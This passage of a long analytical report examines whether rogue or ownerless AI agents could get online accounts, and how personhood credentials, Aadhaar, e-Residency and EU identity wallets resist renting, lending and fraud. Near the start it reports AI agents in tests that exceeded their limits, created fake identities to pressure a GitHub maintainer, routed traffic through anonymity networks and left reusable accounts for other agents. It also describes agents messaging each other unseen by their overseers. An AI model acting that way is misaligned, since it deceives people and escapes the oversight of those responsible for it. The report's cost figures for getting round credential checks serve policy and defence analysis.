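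The agent got past GitHub's sign-up, but an ordinary GitHub account is free and requires no identity document, so this shows only that an agent can pass a light check. The agent used the fake accounts to reach the maintainer, who did not trust it and refused the code. AISI's security team stopped the tests after noticing traffic through an anonymity network.

One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used those accounts. A service that bans an agent's account after a test or an attack may therefore stop several agents, including some that never signed up for an account themselves.

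These incidents are hard to turn into a rate. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by the intended route, though some agents exceeded the limits even with correct instructions. AISI says it is still unclear when the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

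### No documented ownerless agent

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of an ownerless agent obtaining or keeping an account. In every case above, a person or organisation had started the agent and could have stopped it.

The agents closest to the description have their own wallets or mailboxes. But the agent that sent the email Schneier published had an operator, and the iLands agents depend on a platform run by a company. An OpenClaw agent whose owner had forgotten about it would come closer, and so many have been installed that some like this may well exist. Such an agent would still use its owner's computer and accounts, and would probably stop when a payment failed.

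The Hugging Face agents had the skill to take over accounts and servers, but Hyperdimensional points out that they did not try to obtain replacement computing power. They were trying to solve the test and did not need to keep running after it ended. Sourbut (2026) likewise says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have broken out of their own systems and into others, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

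Others think this will change quickly. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers agents that operate outside human control and try to keep themselves running. It warns that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes, 2026, *Guilty On Two Counts*). The cases from 2026 make this more plausible, because agents found working credentials and invented identities without being told to. However, the cases do not show an agent paying for its own server month after month or passing a document check to get paid.

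### What incident reports leave out

The most detailed reports come from organisations that were running the agents. OpenAI and AISI could read transcripts of their agents' actions and sometimes their reasoning. An ownerless agent has no organisation to find and publish its transcripts. A website's operator might see only a valid login, and a victim might blame a human hacker. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence that ownerless agents don't exist than it first appears.

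Companies that run AI agents can miss some of what those agents do online. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know this. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Within two weeks, outside researchers had revealed activity by its agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*). Agents had posted 18,000 messages on one German wiki (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Hijacked a German Wiki*). Those messages were public and still went unreported for months, so a single inconspicuous account could too.

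Other reports may exaggerate what agents can do alone. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected the recent incidents were publicity stunts for the developers' models. That seems unlikely for the GitHub case, because AISI sells no models and the report exposed failures in AISI's own monitoring. The suspicion is more reasonable when the only evidence is a post or an email that a person could have written.

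The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. Many reports of the gym booking trace back to one ABC News investigation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, covers the booking in *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the 2023 test as an incident that harmed the worker, alongside events that researchers did not arrange.

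Failed attempts are the largest gap in the record of these incidents. An agent that gives up at a sign-up form usually does no harm, so nobody reports it. The email to Schneier was unusual in listing the checks that had stopped its sender. AISI published the number of runs in its test, but most of the agents had no reason to try to open an account, so that number is not a count of attempts. Without such a count, these cases can show that an agent got past a particular check, but not how often the check works.

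## Proof-of-personhood systems and the renting of verified humanity

In the GitHub incident, one agent posed as several people to pressure a maintainer. A limit of one account per person would have made this much harder. Personhood credentials let a service enforce such a limit without learning who its users are. But some people who enrolled honestly have sold or rented out their credentials.

### From enrolment to use

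A person enrols by giving an issuer evidence tied to the physical world, such as an iris scan or a passport that they once had to apply for in person. The issuer checks its records for the same iris or passport and refuses anyone it finds there. Otherwise, the applicant's phone creates a random secret, s, and the issuer signs it using a blind signature, a technique that lets it sign s without seeing it.

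When the person later visits a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a secret with the issuer's signature. In a simple version of the scheme, the phone also calculates

pseudonym = F(s, name of service)

where F always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can work backwards from the result to s. The proof has to cover this calculation too, or users could make up their pseudonyms.

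Suppose Alice's phone produces K7Q2 for a forum, M4XD for a hosting company and 9RBT for a marketplace. If she tries to open a second forum account, her phone can only produce K7Q2 again, so the forum refuses. The forum can also use that code to keep her out after a ban. If the forum and the hosting company compare records, they cannot tell that K7Q2 and M4XD are both Alice unless something else links them, such as her internet address. The issuer cannot help them because it never saw s.

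The limit on accounts per person applies separately at each service. Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that if three sites each count Alice once, they count three visitors in total, and nobody can correct that total without linking her visits. An agent with one borrowed credential could therefore open an email account, a hosting account and a freelance account, which may be all it needs.

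### The case in favour

Adler and colleagues based their argument on two things that AI systems could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and forge well-designed cryptographic signatures. They expect credentials to make it harder for one person to run a crowd of fake supporters. A person could also vouch for an AI agent without giving their own name. If the agent did harm and the person failed to put it right, the service could suspend that person's ability to vouch for agents. Even if vouching were voluntary, people with trustworthy agents would have good reason to do it, so an agent without a backer would start to look suspicious, which would be a real handicap for an agent with no owner.

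Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person one credential, to a single worldwide issuer that could shut a person out of much of the internet. If a forum accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts there. They accept this for the sake of privacy and freedom, since five fake supporters do much less damage than 5,000. But an agent with one willing helper could also have five accounts.

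### What different systems accept as evidence

| System | Evidence of a unique person | Weak point at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | A scan of the irises | Someone may fool or tamper with the scanner |
| Pseudonym parties | Attendance at one of several simultaneous gatherings | Organisers may hand out extra tokens |
| Proof of Humanity, BrightID | Other members vouch for the person | Members may vouch for people who do not exist |
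| Idena | Solving puzzles at the same moment as everyone else | Software may learn to solve the puzzles |

An applicant to Proof of Humanity uploads a video of themselves, and an existing member has to vouch for them. For a set period, others can object that the applicant is not human or already has an account (*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, 2023). Applicants also pay a deposit, which a successful challenger can claim. Now that software can generate a convincing video of a person, the system depends heavily on members vouching honestly.

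Idena tests all its participants online at the same time, on the theory that nobody can be in two places at once. Each puzzle shows a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a sensible story, and participants have two minutes to solve six puzzles. The review *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) concluded that Idena successfully provided proof of personhood because AI could not solve the puzzles. Idena had verified 4,012 identities by then.

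The puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022, but they would probably be much less of an obstacle to current models. If an agent could solve them, it could enrol copies of itself without human help. A simpler attack would be to hire real people through gig-work sites to take such tests under central direction, as Ford warned in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*.

### Idena's puppeteers

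This had already begun to happen. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena runs its own blockchain, a public ledger that its members' computers maintain together. Its founders wanted each person to have one account, one vote and an equal share of the tokens the network paid out.

As the Idena network grew, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same wallet at the same time, which suggested that one party held all their secret keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for pay. An operator in Indonesia later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators used modified software that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. An operator in Egypt shared a picture of children taking part,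 who may have thought they were playing a game.

Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers. The tests had correctly verified a different human for each account, but those humans did not control the accounts.

In March 2021 Idena allowed pools to register openly, so that everyone could see how large they were. A registered pool could run one computer for all its accounts instead of one for each. For a pool with a accounts, this changed the operator's profit per round of tests from

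P = a(c + m − t − n)

to

P = a(c + m − t) − n

where c and m are an account's rewards for passing the tests and for helping to maintain the ledger, t is the cost of a participant's time and n is the cost of running a computer. A pool of 100 accounts therefore saved 99n per round. This is the same kind of discount that Maleki and colleagues found in shared SIM cards, and Idena had created it while trying to expose the pools.

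Over the next year or so, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts.

The 40% figure is partly an inference. Ohlhaver and colleagues found signs that someone else held the keys in all 31 of the largest pools, but well-informed people might have handed over their keys for convenience. They argue that these customers would have left traces, such as advertising for the service or complaints about missing payments, and they found neither. The strongest evidence covers the two operators who said they paid participants, and who together had about 14% of accounts. The true share of rented accounts could also be above 40%, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools. Two of the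 three researchers held Idena's tokens and one was a founder of the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned $1.60 to $98 per round, with a median of $14, for roughly half an hour of work every one to three weeks. At the median local wage, half an hour of work cost about $1.09 in Russia and 36 cents in Indonesia. An operator could pay participants that much and keep the rest, though nobody knows how much participants received.

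### World ID and its move into AI agents

World, formerly Worldcoin, is far larger than Idena ever was. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. Two of the lead authors on Adler's paper worked at OpenAI, though the paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system. A World device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*).

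World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 its Orbs had verified almost 18 million people, less than 2% of the billion the company had hoped for, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). World's parent company began laying off staff in June, and its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had already left.

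So few people have enrolled in World ID that a large service could hardly demand it from everyone. The dating app Tinder instead gives verified users a badge. An agent can still sign up without one, though other users may trust it less.

World has also been looking for business customers. In October 2026 it made World ID available to companies that use Zoom, so that people on a call could prove they were not deepfakes, and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey notes that some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of independent demand. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World also launched tools for banks that October, which combine liveness checks, credentials and checks on AI agents.

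The most relevant product for ownerless agents is AgentKit, which World launched in March 2026. It lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, so that websites can confirm the agent is acting for a verified human. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes this as helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". If a site allowed each human only one purchase, an agent could not buy more there by copying itself. AgentKit also works with x402, a system agents can use to make payments, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained reports that World has since extended AgentKit to individual users of popular agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw.

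An agent with no human backer cannot use AgentKit honestly. But if a person links an agent to their World ID and then stops monitoring it, websites may still see it labeled a "human-backed agent". The label shows that somebody once agreed to back the agent, and a person who was paid $30 to do so might never have known what it was for.

### Objections to biometric enrolment

InternetUA reports that several countries have temporarily banned World or investigated it over privacy and data security. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had accused the project of breaking local data collection laws, and that some had since lifted their restrictions.

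An iris is a good basis for a credential because it is hard to change, but this also makes a leak more serious, since a person can't replace a stolen iris scan as they could a password. World has tried to reduce this risk by storing a numerical code by default instead of the iris image.

Letting people delete their data makes it harder to stop them from enrolling twice. An issuer that erases everything about a person who asks to leave will not recognise them if they enrol again, so they could get a second credential while still using the first. To prevent this, the issuer must either keep some record or have a reliable way to cancel the old credential. This problem applies to any system that promises one credential per person, but it is most sensitive when the record is biometric.

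Consent is also doubtful when people have a strong reason to say yes. World has offered cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their eyes, and the offer matters most to people short of money. An employee whose company puts an Orb in the office may not feel free to refuse either.

### The market in World IDs

In May 2023, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. That July, two critics of the project wrote that a World ID had at one point sold for $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who cite both reports, treat the price as an allegation. The figure is also more than three years old, and World has since grown and changed its product, so it gives only a rough idea of the cost.

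These were one-off sales, while Idena's operators kept paying people to come back. The difference may come from how Idena discouraged sales. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone with the secret key could close the account and withdraw the money. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could do this straight after the sale, so buyers had good reason to distrust sellers. Buyers also had to pass the next round of tests. Operators who hired people and kept the keys themselves avoided both problems. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that account sales may be an early stage, and that rental takes over once a system makes sales difficult. The order of events in Idena supports this, though it is only one network.

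### Why one credential per person does not stop renting

The issuer's check at enrolment remains accurate even if the person later gives the phone to somebody else, and the service receives the same valid proof whether the person, a buyer or a program is using the credential. Porcelli acknowledges that his own design, which would use government-issued identities, has this limit. It would let a site confirm that a person vouches for a visitor, but not that the same person is reading the page.

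A person can also keep their credential, use it to pass the personhood check when opening an account, and give the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this in bulk if services let one credential open unlimited accounts. They compare these farms to the workers who solve CAPTCHAs for bots today.

Stopping all handovers of verified accounts to AI agents would also stop legitimate ones, since many people want an assistant to use their accounts. A legitimate handover involves the same proof of personhood as an illegitimate one, but the person still directs the agent and will answer for it.

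### What would make renting harder

A service could ask for a fresh face check whenever someone uses the credential. World proposed comparing faces on the user's phone, which would keep the images private. But it acknowledged that the phone might not be running the right program or using real camera input, the same weakness that injection attacks exploit in bank checks. A willing lender could also look into the camera when asked. The lender would have to be available every time, which might seriously hinder an agent that logs in hourly but not one that logs in monthly. Honest users would also be interrupted, and some would fail the check because their face had changed or their camera was poor.

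Expiry dates have a similar effect. A credential that expires after a month loses its value to a buyer unless the person renews it. Idena went further by retesting everyone every one to three weeks, and its operators responded by paying people for each test. The frequent tests were also inconvenient, and during the period studied they started at 13:30 UTC, the middle of the night in New Zealand. For World, a similar rule would mean regular trips to an Orb. But Adler and colleagues point out that short expiry periods can be good for privacy, because the issuer needs to keep less information for cancelling lost credentials.

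If the rightful holder can easily cancel a credential and get a new one, a buyer cannot rely on keeping it. This would be very useful against theft but less so against rental, because a lender who cancels the credential also loses the income. World planned to let people replace a lost ID by returning to an Orb, but had not introduced this by the end of 2023. Replacement can also weaken the limit on accounts. In the simple scheme above, a new secret gives Alice new pseudonyms everywhere, so the forum that banned her would not recognize her. The issuer could prevent this by linking her old and new credentials, but this would reduce her privacy somewhat.

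Penalties deter only people who have something to lose. A service can ban the lender's pseudonym, but somebody who never wanted an account there may not care. A ban across all services would hurt more, but it would require services to recognise the same person everywhere, which the pseudonyms prevent. Harsh penalties would also fall on people who had not understood what they were agreeing to. Idena warned such participants in the test window, but the warnings generally did not work.

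Rate limits seem the least intrusive of these measures because a service needs to know nothing about its users beyond their credentials. It can allow each credential one account, or a few, and limit how many messages each account sends. An attacker who wants more accounts then has to find more people. The limit on accounts does not hinder an agent that needs only one, and it will annoy people with a good reason to keep separate accounts, such as one for work and one for discussing an illness privately.

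Services can also look for signs that a program is using an account, such as activity at all hours. This may catch a rented account that passes the credential check, but it requires services to watch their users more closely.

### Ten accounts or 10,000

The table assumes that a service allows one account per person and that the agent must rent or buy a credential for each account. It uses the alleged World ID price and two Idena rewards, one close to the lowest and the other the median. The rewards stand in for prices because an agent that wanted to outbid an Idena operator might have to offer about what the account earned.

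| Price per credential | Ten accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $30 once | $300 | $300,000 |
| $2 for a check every two weeks | $520 a year | $520,000 a year |
| $14 for a check every two weeks | $3,640 a year | $3.64 million a year |

An agent that costs $6 a day to run could buy ten credentials at $30 each for $300, the cost of running it for 50 days. Renting them at $14 per check would cost more than its other expenses, so it would need a good income or fewer accounts. Personhood checks would also raise the price of a large network of fake accounts more than a hundredfold, since 10,000 phone codes cost $2,600 at the average American price and 10,000 credentials would cost $300,000. A well-funded group could still afford this. Credentials for the 6,200 accounts in Mukherjee and colleagues' troll-farm estimate would cost $186,000, about 15% of what the real troll farm spent in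 a month.

These prices apply to accounts at a single service. Alice gets a new pseudonym at each service, so ten credentials give her ten accounts at each of 1,000 services. That is also 10,000 accounts, but they cost $300.

The 10,000-account network would also have trouble finding enough people. The biggest operator in Idena had roughly 1,500 accounts, so recruiting 10,000 people would take much more effort, although they would be only one in 1,800 of World's verified users. If each account is banned after ten days and the service never accepts that person's credential again, keeping ten accounts open takes 365 people and $10,950 a year. Keeping 10,000 open takes 365,000 people a year, about 2% of everyone World has verified, and costs nearly $11 million. The price per person would probably also rise as the cheapest lenders ran out.

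## National digital identity and the lending of credentials

A service that wants strong evidence about its customers is more likely to get it from a government than from a personhood project, because state identity systems can cover far more people. India's Aadhaar has about 1.34 billion live holders, according to Digital India's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details*, while World's Orbs have verified almost 18 million people. Governments can also supply a legal name, which personhood credentials deliberately leave out.

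Aadhaar, Estonia's e-Residency and the European Union's identity wallets take different approaches:

| | Aadhaar | e-Residency | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a service learns | A yes or no, or selected details | Legal name and Estonian personal code | The details the user agrees to share |
| Foreigners living abroad | Not covered | Covered, as the main purpose | Generally not covered |
| Companies | Not covered | Holders can found and run one | Covered |
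| Duty on private email, hosting and freelance providers | None | None | Some large ones must accept it, probably from late 2027 |

### Aadhaar

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) links to a person's fingerprints, irises, photograph and basic details in a central database. To verify someone's identity, an organisation sends UIDAI the person's number and other information to check. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, this can be personal details such as a name, a one-time code sent to the phone or email address on record, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or a combination of these.

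The database compares the submission with that one person's record and returns yes or no. A separate service, e-KYC, passes on the person's details, and UIDAI requires a code or a biometric for it. The choice matters for an agent because someone who has lent it an identity can forward a code in seconds but must be present in person for a fingerprint scan.

Aadhaar can also enforce a limit on accounts. The 2021 regulations, published by Indian Kanoon, define a "UID token", a 72-character string specific to one person and one requesting organisation. It serves much the same purpose as the pseudonyms in a personhood system, but UIDAI generates the tokens, so it can tell which ones belong to the same person.

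India's Aadhaar system handled 2.31 billion authentications in November 2025, according to Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). About 283 million used face recognition, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The system also handled 472 million e-KYC checks that month (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

The Press Information Bureau announced that rules from January 2025 extended online Aadhaar authentication to private services in areas such as e-commerce and travel. A company must apply through the relevant government department, UIDAI reviews the request, and the IT ministry approves it, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI expands Aadhaar authentication to private sector for public interest services*.

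Offline verification, a newer method, is easier. The holder stores a credential, digitally signed by UIDAI, in a phone app and shares all or part of it. The company checks the signature without contacting the central database, and can ask for a face check on the phone, according to UIDAI's *Aadhaar offline verification Handbook* (2026). The Paypers' *India expands Aadhaar digital identity system amid privacy concerns* gives the example of proving one's age without revealing a full birth date.

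Companies register for this route with a tax number, incorporation papers and some technical details. UIDAI's *Offline Verification Seeking Entity (OVSE)* (2026) lists the gig economy and recruitment among the intended uses, so an Indian freelance marketplace could apply. It would have to register in its own name, because a registered company may not verify people for another. At least 100 organisations joined within three months of the launch, according to Press Information Bureau's *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar Based Offline Verification* (2026).

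A worldwide marketplace could not require Aadhaar from everyone. Foreigners qualify only after living in India for at least 182 days of the previous 12 months, according to UIDAI's *I am Foreign National residing in India*. For most of them, the number expires with their visa or passport, as UIDAI explains elsewhere. The government also sends most of their applications to the Bureau of Immigration, according to a reply published by the Parliament of India. Resident foreigners have received 11,272 Aadhaar numbers, according to an undated article on TaxTMI, or about one for every 119,000 current Aadhaar holders.

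### e-Residency

Since 2014, Estonia has offered e-Residency to people who live elsewhere. An applicant submits passport details online, and the police run a background check. The applicant then collects a smart card in person and gives fingerprints. The card holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, each with its own PIN. It does not give its holder a right to live in Estonia, and it is not a travel document.

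An online service that accepts the card checks a signature made with one of these keys and learns the holder's name and Estonian personal code. The code is the same for every service, so two services can easily link their records, which they could not do with Aadhaar's tokens.

The card also lets its holder set up and run an Estonian company from abroad. This could be more useful to an agent than the identity itself, because a company can be the named customer of a hosting provider and can invoice clients. One person can found several companies, so a limit of one account per company is much looser than a limit of one per person. The police check the applicant, but they cannot know what the companies will do later or who will have the card's PINs. If a company commits fraud, its only director may live on another continent, and Estonian investigators would then need another government's help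 to question them.

Banks and payment firms run their own checks on companies registered by e-residents and can refuse them accounts. An agent that borrowed an e-resident's card could therefore register a company fairly quickly, but might not be able to open an account for it.

### EU identity wallets

An EU identity wallet is a phone app that holds a person's national digital identity and documents such as driving licences and diplomas. Member states must offer one to citizens, residents and businesses, according to Kennedys' *The European Digital Identity Framework*. Manaila and Tullis explain that a state can build the wallet itself, appoint a private company to build it, or recognise a wallet built independently.

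The wallet lets people reveal some details and hide the rest. In one common format, the issuer calculates a short code, called a digest, for each detail:

digest = H(salt, name of detail, value)

Like F in the personhood scheme, H is a function that nobody can work backwards from its result. The salt is a random number that prevents anyone from guessing the value by trial and error. The issuer signs the list of digests. To show that she is over 18, Alice sends the signed list with the salt and value for that one detail. The service recalculates the digest, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature, but it cannot read her name or address.

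The signed list would look the same on every visit, so two services could compare copies and discover that they had the same customer. An issuer can prevent this by giving the wallet a batch of lists with different salts and keys, each for a single use.

The wallet also ties the credential to secure hardware, much as device-bound sessions tie a login to one computer. The signed list includes a public key. When the service sends a challenge, Alice enters a PIN or uses a biometric, and the hardware then uses the matching private key to answer. A credential copied to another phone therefore doesn't work.

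Much of the surrounding system is unfinished. De Marco (2026) counts 133 requirements in the technical framework that directly affect how wallets and services decide whom to trust, including rules for registering services and revoking credentials.

#### The end-2026 deadline

Every EU member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In late October, the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* still listed three countries with wallets in production (Denmark, France and Italy), eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots, out of the 37 it follows.

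Even these three may not fully comply. Their apps work nationally, but formal EU notification is pending, and Denmark's app still lacks some required functions. On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, because the European Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

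Services get more time to start accepting wallets. The unofficial guide *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity* gives late 2027 as the expected date from which very large platforms, banks and telecoms companies must accept them where they require strong authentication. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026* gives mid-2027 for regulated businesses. The later date seems right, since the regulation allows 36 months from its first implementing acts, which took effect in December 2024.

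A service that has to accept digital identity wallets doesn't necessarily have to require them. Using a wallet is voluntary, and people can keep using other kinds of electronic identity, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. A large email provider might have to let users log in with a wallet, but it could still let an agent sign up with a phone code.

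### Forgery and theft

Digital signatures make these credentials very hard to forge if the keys are sound. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips on Estonian identity cards that could have let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them. It knew of no attack that had exploited the flaw.

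People leave fingerprints on things they touch, and a signature does not protect those prints. The Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS) lets customers withdraw cash at a local operator's terminal with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. Police in Kolkata found that fraudsters had been downloading land deeds and copying Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints from them, according to Biometric Update's *India pushes liveness detection to biometric devices to cut payments fraud*. The fraudsters could then use the prints to make artificial fingertips. In a 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, the government said that AePS fraud most often involves Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints compromised elsewhere.

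The number of cases is very uncertain. Citizens had reported about 29,000 AePS frauds on the national cybercrime portal by July 2024, according to another reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), but the crime statistics do not count biometric cloning separately. Biometric Update's *India’s Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases* reports that, according to India's cybercrime agency, AePS accounted for 11% of online financial scams in 2023, and that the agency's helpline received 1.3 million complaints that year. If the 11% applied to all of those complaints, there would have been about 143,000 cases in 2023 alone.

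In DNA India's *UIDAI implements fingerprint liveliness*, an unnamed official estimates that fraud occurs about 0.005% of the time. Even at that low rate, the 15.07 billion transactions that the article says AePS had enabled would include about 750,000 fraudulent ones, roughly 26 times the number of reports on the portal. The gap may exist because victims who lost small sums didn't report them, or because the official's rate was a guess.

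In February 2023, UIDAI introduced software to tell live fingers from copies, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication*. The payments operator also gave banks a free tool for monitoring fraud in real time, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Transactions and financial fraud through Aadhar Enabled Payment System* (2023). Claims fell as the liveness software spread, but some fraud continued.

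The central bank later issued rules on the people who run the terminals. The Reserve Bank of India's *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires banks to verify each operator's identity, repeat the check after three months of inactivity and watch for unusual activity. These rules address the risk that an operator is part of the fraud, which no fingerprint scanner can remove. An AI agent has no body, so it would need such an accomplice to use a copied fingerprint.

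Mumbai police also found bank employees opening accounts for criminals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Spike In Aadhaar Payment Frauds Raises Security Concerns*. An unnamed expert told the newspaper that contract staff had targets such as 70 new accounts a month, which gives them a reason to ask few questions.

Keys in secure hardware are harder to steal than fingerprints, which a thief can copy from the print on a land deed. The thief can still try to enrol a new device in the victim's name. If a text-message code is enough to replace a lost phone, the identity wallet is only as secure as the phone number.

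### Coercion and willing lending

Most adults in Sweden, Norway and Denmark log in to banks and public services with an electronic ID that banks issue or helped to develop. It is called BankID in Sweden and Norway and MitID in Denmark. The issuer checks the customer's identity once, and the customer then approves each login, usually in an app with a code or a biometric check.

National digital IDs are convenient partly because they work almost everywhere, which also makes their misuse more dangerous. A violent partner can force someone to approve a loan. A relative or carer who helps with the bills may know the code and use it for something else. Strangers phone people, pretend to be from the bank and talk them into approving a login. In all these cases the cryptography works correctly, and the system records a valid approval from the right device.

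Sweden's BankID now makes users scan a moving QR code when they start a login on another screen. This stops a caller from starting a login and asking the victim to tap "approve". It does not protect someone whose abuser is in the room. It would also only slightly hinder an AI agent if someone were willing to lend it their BankID, since the agent could stream its screen to that person's computer for them to scan the code.

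Willing lending is the hardest case because nobody involved has a reason to complain. Much of it is innocent, as when a daughter uses her father's ID to pay his electricity bill. An ID check on the father's own phone does not show whether his daughter, a fraudster or an AI agent will use the account afterwards. The Americans who lent their names to North Korean workers passed much more intrusive checks than this one.

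### What discourages lending

Direct evidence on how to prevent lending is thin, because successful lending looks like ordinary use. There are four main approaches.

Liability gives holders a reason to refuse to lend their credentials. But the law also has to protect victims of misuse, and a lender can claim to be a victim. Norway's Financial Contracts Act, in force since 2023, caps what most people owe when somebody else misuses their electronic signature. The cap does not protect holders who deliberately broke the rules and must have seen the danger, but a bank would have to show both. Innocent people are also likely to be blamed by mistake. A senior Mumbai officer told The Free Press Journal that police had arrested many people who turned out to have no direct part in the crime. Liability probably works best when payments to the lender leave a record, as they did in the North Korean cases.

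Notices of use mainly help victims of theft, since a willing lender already knows about the use. The Aadhaar app shows a history of authentications and lets holders lock their biometrics. Locking them would have stopped many of the cash withdrawals if the victims had known about the feature. A notice might still help a lender who agreed to one account and then sees that the borrower has opened five.

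Revoking a lent credential can end the arrangement quickly if services check for revocation. Many services check an identity only at sign-up, so an agent could keep its account after the issuer cancels the credential used to open it. With offline Aadhaar verification, a company can save the signed data and does not have to contact UIDAI again. A service would have to ask for new proof periodically to benefit from revocation, and a willing lender could supply that proof.

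A service can limit accounts per credential without relying on anyone's honesty, for example by allowing one account per Aadhaar token. As with rented personhood credentials, this barely affects an agent that needs only one account at each service. Such limits also conflict with privacy. If a wallet proves only that its holder is over 18, the service can't recognise the same person later, so it must ask for something more identifying to count accounts.

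### The cost of asking everyone for identity

The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A service that required such proof would exclude them, even if it had no problem with rogue agents. Others have documents but lack a suitable phone or cannot travel to an enrolment centre.

People who have a digital identity can still fail the check. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of Aadhaar authentications for government services failed. The technology has improved since then, and a failed attempt may succeed on a second try. But at the volume of November 2025, even a 1% failure rate would mean 23 million failures a month. Worn fingerprints are common among manual labourers and older people, so the same people are likely to fail repeatedly.

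Identity checks also create records of what people do. When an organisation checks someone's Aadhaar online, UIDAI learns which organisation asked and when. Offline verification and EU wallets reduce this tracking by letting the service check a signature by itself. The service still has to store whatever it asked for, and stored documents attract thieves. In India, criminals committed bank fraud with fingerprints that land registries had collected to prevent property fraud.

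### The weakest identity a service accepts

A worldwide freelance site has users from countries that issue signed digital credentials and from countries with incomplete registers that no foreign company can consult. The site has to either accept a photograph of a paper document from users in the second group of countries or turn them away.

An agent can choose which kind of applicant to impersonate. If the site accepts n kinds of identity, and p is what it costs an attacker to get an account with each, then

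price of entry = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform accepts EU wallets, e-Residency cards and document scans, and that borrowing a wallet costs $500, borrowing a card costs $300 and passing with a doctored scan costs $20. A rogue agent could then get an account for $20, even if the EU made its wallets impossible to borrow. If the platform stopped accepting scans, the price would rise to $300, but every honest freelancer with no other accepted credential would be excluded. For similar reasons, strict SIM registration in one country does little for a platform that accepts phone numbers from every country.

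The real gap may be smaller if the site pays out only to an account in the same name, as Upwork does, because a cheap document does not come with a matching bank account. The site can also check applicants with weak documents more closely, although this means treating people with suspicion because of where they were born.

Another option is to let people join with weak documents but limit what they can do. A site might cap their earnings at $200 a month until they provide stronger ones. That would make large frauds much less attractive. But an agent that costs $6 a day to run needs only about $180 a month, so it could cover its costs indefinitely without reaching the cap.

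## Legitimate AI agent traffic and human-only checks

Account controls have long treated automation as a sign of abuse. A program filling in a sign-up form probably belonged to a spammer, so a website could block it without losing a customer. This is less true now that people send AI agents to compare prices, book travel and fill in forms for them. A shop that blocks every program may lose sales, but allowing programs may also let in an agent with no owner.

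### Counting agent visits

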